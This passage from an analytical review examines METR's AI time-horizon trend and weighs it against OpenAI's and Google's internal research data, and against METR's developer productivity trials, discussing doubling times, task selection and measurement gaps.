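The design of the tasks may matter more. Every example contained all the information needed, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. An agent on one of METR's long tasks has to explore files, run programs and recover from mistakes. If a worker takes two days over a report because they have to gather the facts, a model given those facts in its instructions can skip most of that work, and the reported time is a poor measure of what the model had to do.

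### Why a doubling can mean so little

Mertens and colleagues calculated that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. They warned that this figure is misleading when the curve of success rate against task length is so flat.

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people 1.5 hours. The curve is so flat that the success rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take about 48 hours. METR put the horizon of GPT-4o, released that quarter, at less than ten minutes. By the third quarter of 2025, success on 1.5-hour tasks had risen to about 70%, which would put the 50% horizon at roughly 2,000 hours, or a working year, far longer than nearly all the tasks in the study. The models did improve, but a rise of about ten percentage points increased the calculated horizon more than fortyfold.

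The paper's preferred measure is the success rate at fixed task lengths, where the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. This is the "rising tide" in the title, as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which models suddenly become able to do tasks of a certain length.

Doubling times from different studies therefore can't be compared directly as measures of progress. They can be converted into yearly growth in the odds of success on a given task, using a rough slope for each study:

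| Study | Doubling time | Increase in odds of failure when task length doubles | Yearly growth in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and Schmitt, with GPT-5.4's slope | 75 days | 2.3× | About 58× |
| METR's TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8× | About 5× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2.7 months | 1.08× | About 1.4× |

Horizons doubled at almost the same rate on Project Euler and on the tasks from across the economy, but the improvement in models' chances of success differed greatly between the two.

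### Which results recur

Time horizons have grown exponentially in nearly every field where longer tasks are clearly harder for AI. In software, mathematics and hacking, recent doubling times range from about two to six months, and the hacking studies also found faster growth since 2024. The studies tested many of the same AI models, often on tasks that a program could score, so their results aren't fully independent, but they do show that METR's choice of tasks didn't create the trend.

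A model's time horizon differs from one set of tasks to another. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite but a little over three hours in both the Lyptus and Project Euler studies. METR ranked it well ahead of GPT-5.4, but Holmes and Schmitt ranked it slightly behind, though their intervals overlapped widely.

The method depends on a link between task length and success, which is even less consistent. The link is strong on Project Euler and METR's tasks, but weak on the video questions and the text-based tasks from across the economy. Nguyen and Fithian argue that a horizon is useful only if human time closely tracks difficulty for AI. Anyone extending the method to a new field should test this link before calculating a doubling time. Where it is weak, success rates are a better measure of progress.

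## Does the trend describe real work?

AI agents have become much better at METR's tasks, but critics of the chart doubt that this progress extends to most of the work that employers pay for.

### The objection

Critics argue that few jobs consist of tasks like those in the suite. A program has to be able to score each task, and someone who has never seen it before has to be able to do it from written instructions. A software engineer, by contrast, may have to find out what a customer really wants, work on code that colleagues are also changing, and live with any mistakes for years.

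If a program can score a task, an AI company can train its models repeatedly on similar tasks. METR's suite would then contain the kind of work on which models improve fastest, but jobs may contain little of that work. *How to game the METR plot* gives this as the reason METR's trend is unlikely to carry over to other work.

Witkin bases his version on METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues had plotted success on the messier half of their tasks separately, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. They thought messier tasks were more like real work, so Witkin argues this should have been their main result. But the messier tasks are also longer, so models would have done worse on them even if messiness made no difference.

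Naam had evidence that didn't exist when Witkin wrote. By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had published data on how well agents did at the companies' own research. Naam argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks even within computer science, and that agents can do only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He doesn't blame METR or other forecasters, because they had no such data when they made their projections.

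The objection combines two claims. The first is that the measured horizons are too long, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks can do only much shorter jobs in practice. The second is that the horizons are growing faster than agents' ability to do real work.

Either claim could be true without the other. If an agent's horizon for real work were always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the doubling time would still be correct. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon in real work about a year later than on the chart. If horizons for real work instead doubled half as often, the delay would keep growing.

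### What METR concedes and what it defends

In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, accepted much of the argument about the level. He wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. To show how much horizons differ between fields, he put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

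Kwa also conceded that the choice of tasks could bias the results. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Companies can train on any automatically scored task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would therefore need to create tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which Kwa thought would be hard.

Time horizons are also hard to interpret for long projects, because most work that takes months requires collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained and never involve going back and forth with a person. Kwa therefore thought there was no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the agent can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do one with no feedback.

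He still defended the growth rate on software and research tasks. He thought the most important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast of a one-month horizon in about 2030. METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so he argued that even errors that depend on a task's length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

A 10,000-fold range is about 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of three relative to its shortest, about 1.6 of those doublings wouldn't be real, and the true doubling time would be about 14% longer. That is a small correction to the long-run trend, but the same error would have a larger effect on recent growth. The best horizon rose from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is fewer than five doublings, and the error would remove a third of them.

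Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a similar warning, that METR's estimates for long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Some of Witkin's readers defended the chart. One agreed with much of his criticism but thought the hours on the vertical axis mattered less than the straight line on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that AI is improving exponentially. This is a good reply to complaints about how high the hours are, but it doesn't answer the claim about growth, because a straight line on METR's tasks can't show how fast agents are improving at anything else.

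### What OpenAI's agents finish

The most detailed evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its main figures. From March to October, the share of delegated research tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

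OpenAI had described its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI agent reviewed records of the work and classified each task as a success or failure. The length of a task was an estimate of how long it would take a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

If the November figures use the same method, they differ from METR's in that the tasks are real, nobody timed people doing them, and no fixed test decided whether the agent had succeeded. An error by the classifier could therefore change both the success rate and which group of tasks a result is counted in.

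Leaving out uncertain outcomes also brings back some of the selection that Naam objects to. It is easier to tell whether an agent has fixed a broken program than whether it has given good advice about what to study next, so OpenAI's figures probably still favour work with clear results, though less than METR's do. If so, agents may do even worse on the research that OpenAI left out.

Counting only unaided successes pushes the figures the other way. In the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. A researcher who sees an agent making a mistake will usually correct it straight away, even though the agent might have recovered by itself. Nobody steps in during METR's tests, so the agent gets the chance to recover.

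### How changing delegation affects the success rate

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices changed during 2026. As they learn what agents are good at, they can raise the success rate just by delegating more of that work.

The effect could be large, because success varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. At those rates, agents would succeed 52% of the time if researchers delegated equal numbers of both, and about 66% of the time if three quarters of the tasks were checks on training runs.

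OpenAI found that the use of agents to monitor runs increased notably between January and August. But its researchers also began to delegate longer and more high-level tasks. Among tasks of similar length, such as two to four hours, the newer ones may be harder, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

The published success rates can't show which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks, as METR does with its suite.

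### How large is the gap?

The success rates allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. For the table, each group of tasks is represented by its midpoint length on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones. METR's logistic curve is then fitted through the two success rates for each month.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
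|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In November, the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, about 12 times the October figure for OpenAI's delegated work. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that puts the delegated work about 13 months behind METR's measurements.

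Naam compares 80% horizons and finds larger gaps. He estimates that the METR horizon is 33 times the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The Google data come from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also compares the companies' figures with the best model available from any developer on 1 September, whose horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

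For the METR horizons in these ratios, Naam uses estimates converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not METR's own measurements. The conversion is least certain for the newest models, because METR's older task suite could no longer measure the strongest ones precisely.

The 26.7-hour estimate looks much too high. It is an 80% horizon, yet it almost equals the 50% horizon METR measured in November. On METR's older suite, recent models' 80% horizons were usually a fifth or a sixth of their 50% horizons. If that ratio holds for the new tasks, the best public models have an 80% horizon of about five hours, roughly 25 times OpenAI's figure and 33 times Google's.

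The ratios of 33 and 41 are more plausible. If Naam used the same internal horizons for them, they imply that the companies' models have 80% horizons of a little over six hours on METR's tasks, only slightly more than the five hours suggested by METR's own measurements. The gap is therefore real and large even without the ECI, although the two larger ratios exaggerate it about fivefold.

Differences in the human times may account for much of the gap. METR times people who don't know the project, and on tasks from its own code repository, they took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time it estimates. If its estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's baseliners 15 hours or more.

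That would make METR's chart and OpenAI's data consistent, but the chart would still be a poor guide for a manager deciding what to delegate. The manager's staff already know the project, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon would replace far fewer than 27 hours of their work.

### Naam's critics

In an addendum, Naam responds to criticisms that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

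The ECI criticism is strong against the ratios of 133 and 177 but weaker against 33 and 41, for the reasons above. The point about Anthropic is also stronger against the larger ratios. OpenAI's researchers presumably use mostly OpenAI's models, so comparing their results with the best model from any company combines the gap between models with the gap between kinds of work. The smaller ratios avoid this by using the companies' own models.

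Naam includes little or no Anthropic data because, he says, the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The nearest equivalent, reported by The Rundown AI, is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the estimate. This share can't be converted into a time horizon because it doesn't show how often Claude fails at tasks of a given length.

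Impossible tasks would affect 80% horizons more than 50% horizons. A researcher may give an agent a job without knowing whether anyone could do it. If one in five tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them.

A smaller share of impossible tasks would explain only part of the gap. If one in ten of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, leaving those out would lengthen the implied 80% horizon in October from about 16 minutes to 26, still less than a tenth of five hours.

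### Costlier tasks

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues found a similar gap among METR's own tasks. Agents did worse on more expensive tasks than on cheaper ones that take people the same time. The results on the more expensive tasks were closer to OpenAI's internal figures. Doubling times were similar for both sets of tasks.

Both results come from the same evaluation, so neither OpenAI's choice of what to delegate nor its classifier can explain the gap between them. Benchmark builders with limited budgets have a reason to choose cheap tasks. If agents are better at those tasks, the benchmark will overstate the length of job they can do, but it may still give the right doubling time.

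The result doesn't settle what happens on tasks that need judgment, for which METR has no comparable doubling time.

### Is real work improving more slowly?

OpenAI's figures also provide a check on METR's growth rate. Between March and October, the odds of unaided success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. With the shared slope that METR's TH1.1 figures imply, a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would raise the odds about threefold over those seven months. By this measure, agents improved at OpenAI's research about as fast as METR's trend predicts.

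The implied horizons in the table above are less favourable. The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is just outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. With only two success rates per month, though, the difference means little. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third.

The 80% horizon grew so slowly because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He concludes that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening.

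Naam's comparison is the best evidence for a lower growth rate, and it matters because much work needs high reliability. According to METR's January note, some tasks that are critical or hard to check need 98% reliability or more. But the comparison covers only four months. The flatter curve could also reflect a change in what researchers delegated, for example if they started giving agents harder short tasks or kept the easiest short tasks for simpler tools.

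The rate of progress also depends on the kind of work. At OpenAI, the failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a pace that would halve it in about 14 months. On text-based tasks from across the economy, Mertens and colleagues found that halving the failure rate took more than two years. OpenAI's researchers do work much like METR's tasks, so results on those tasks are better evidence about AI research than about most jobs.

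Witkin has a separate argument that METR's growth rate is too high. Models may have seen the solutions to some tasks during training, which would raise their scores only on those tasks. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite with METR's ratings of this risk. Eleven families had tasks with public solutions, and ten more had tasks that were themselves public.

Memorised solutions would exaggerate growth only if they helped newer models more than older ones, which is possible. Most horizons hardly changed when METR left out the tasks it had published, but that check doesn't cover tasks whose solutions were public for other reasons. OpenAI's data are more useful because its researchers were delegating new work. If agents' odds of success tripled on that work too, memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of METR's trend.

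ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's time horizons and found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the horizons much more than their doubling times. This uncertainty is therefore also a stronger objection to the length of the horizons than to their growth rate. The recalculation used METR's tasks, so it can't show whether other work would have the same doubling time.

### Do agents save people time?

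An employer may care less about what an agent can finish alone than about how much faster people work with it. Time horizons don't measure that speedup. Kwa points out that to estimate it, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR has therefore also run experiments with people.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. They described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The best models at the time had horizons of one to two hours, so AI with a horizon of that length could still slow down people who knew their projects well. The trial tested early-2025 tools and is now mainly of historical interest.

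METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February:

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
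| Ten from the first study | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. Becker and colleagues also considered the new data unreliable, because developers who expected the most from AI had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

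Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Becker and colleagues thought the true time savings were probably larger than the results showed, but had only very weak evidence of how much larger.

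*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum analysis, tried to account for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Its author stressed that this was a way to explore the selection problem, not a best guess. In its progress report that month, METR was more confident and concluded that newer models were materially speeding developers up.

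These trials can't test METR's doubling time. People were slower with AI in early 2025 and probably faster by early 2026, which shows that agents became more useful. But the time a person saves depends on their skill and how much checking the work needs, so it has no fixed relationship to the length of task an agent can do alone.

An agent can also save time without adding value, for example by making it ten times faster to build a chart that nobody needed. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May, defining speed as the difference in how long tasks take and value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. Developers in METR's second trial said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted, so the hours saved on those tasks may not measure what they gained.

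OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents valuable even though the agents fail more than half of the longer tasks. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgment. An agent can be useful at a low success rate if its failures are easy to spot, and a researcher can run several at once.

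METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of a different kind of experiment, in which everyone worked on the same problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants had eight hours of active working time with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

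This design avoids two of the earlier problems, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses which tasks to submit. But it measures the difference between two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Making a script run faster is also a task with a clear numerical score, and critics think METR's time horizons already overrepresent that kind of work.

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic also drew much of its evidence from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic could be progressing more slowly on research without them. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR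 analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.
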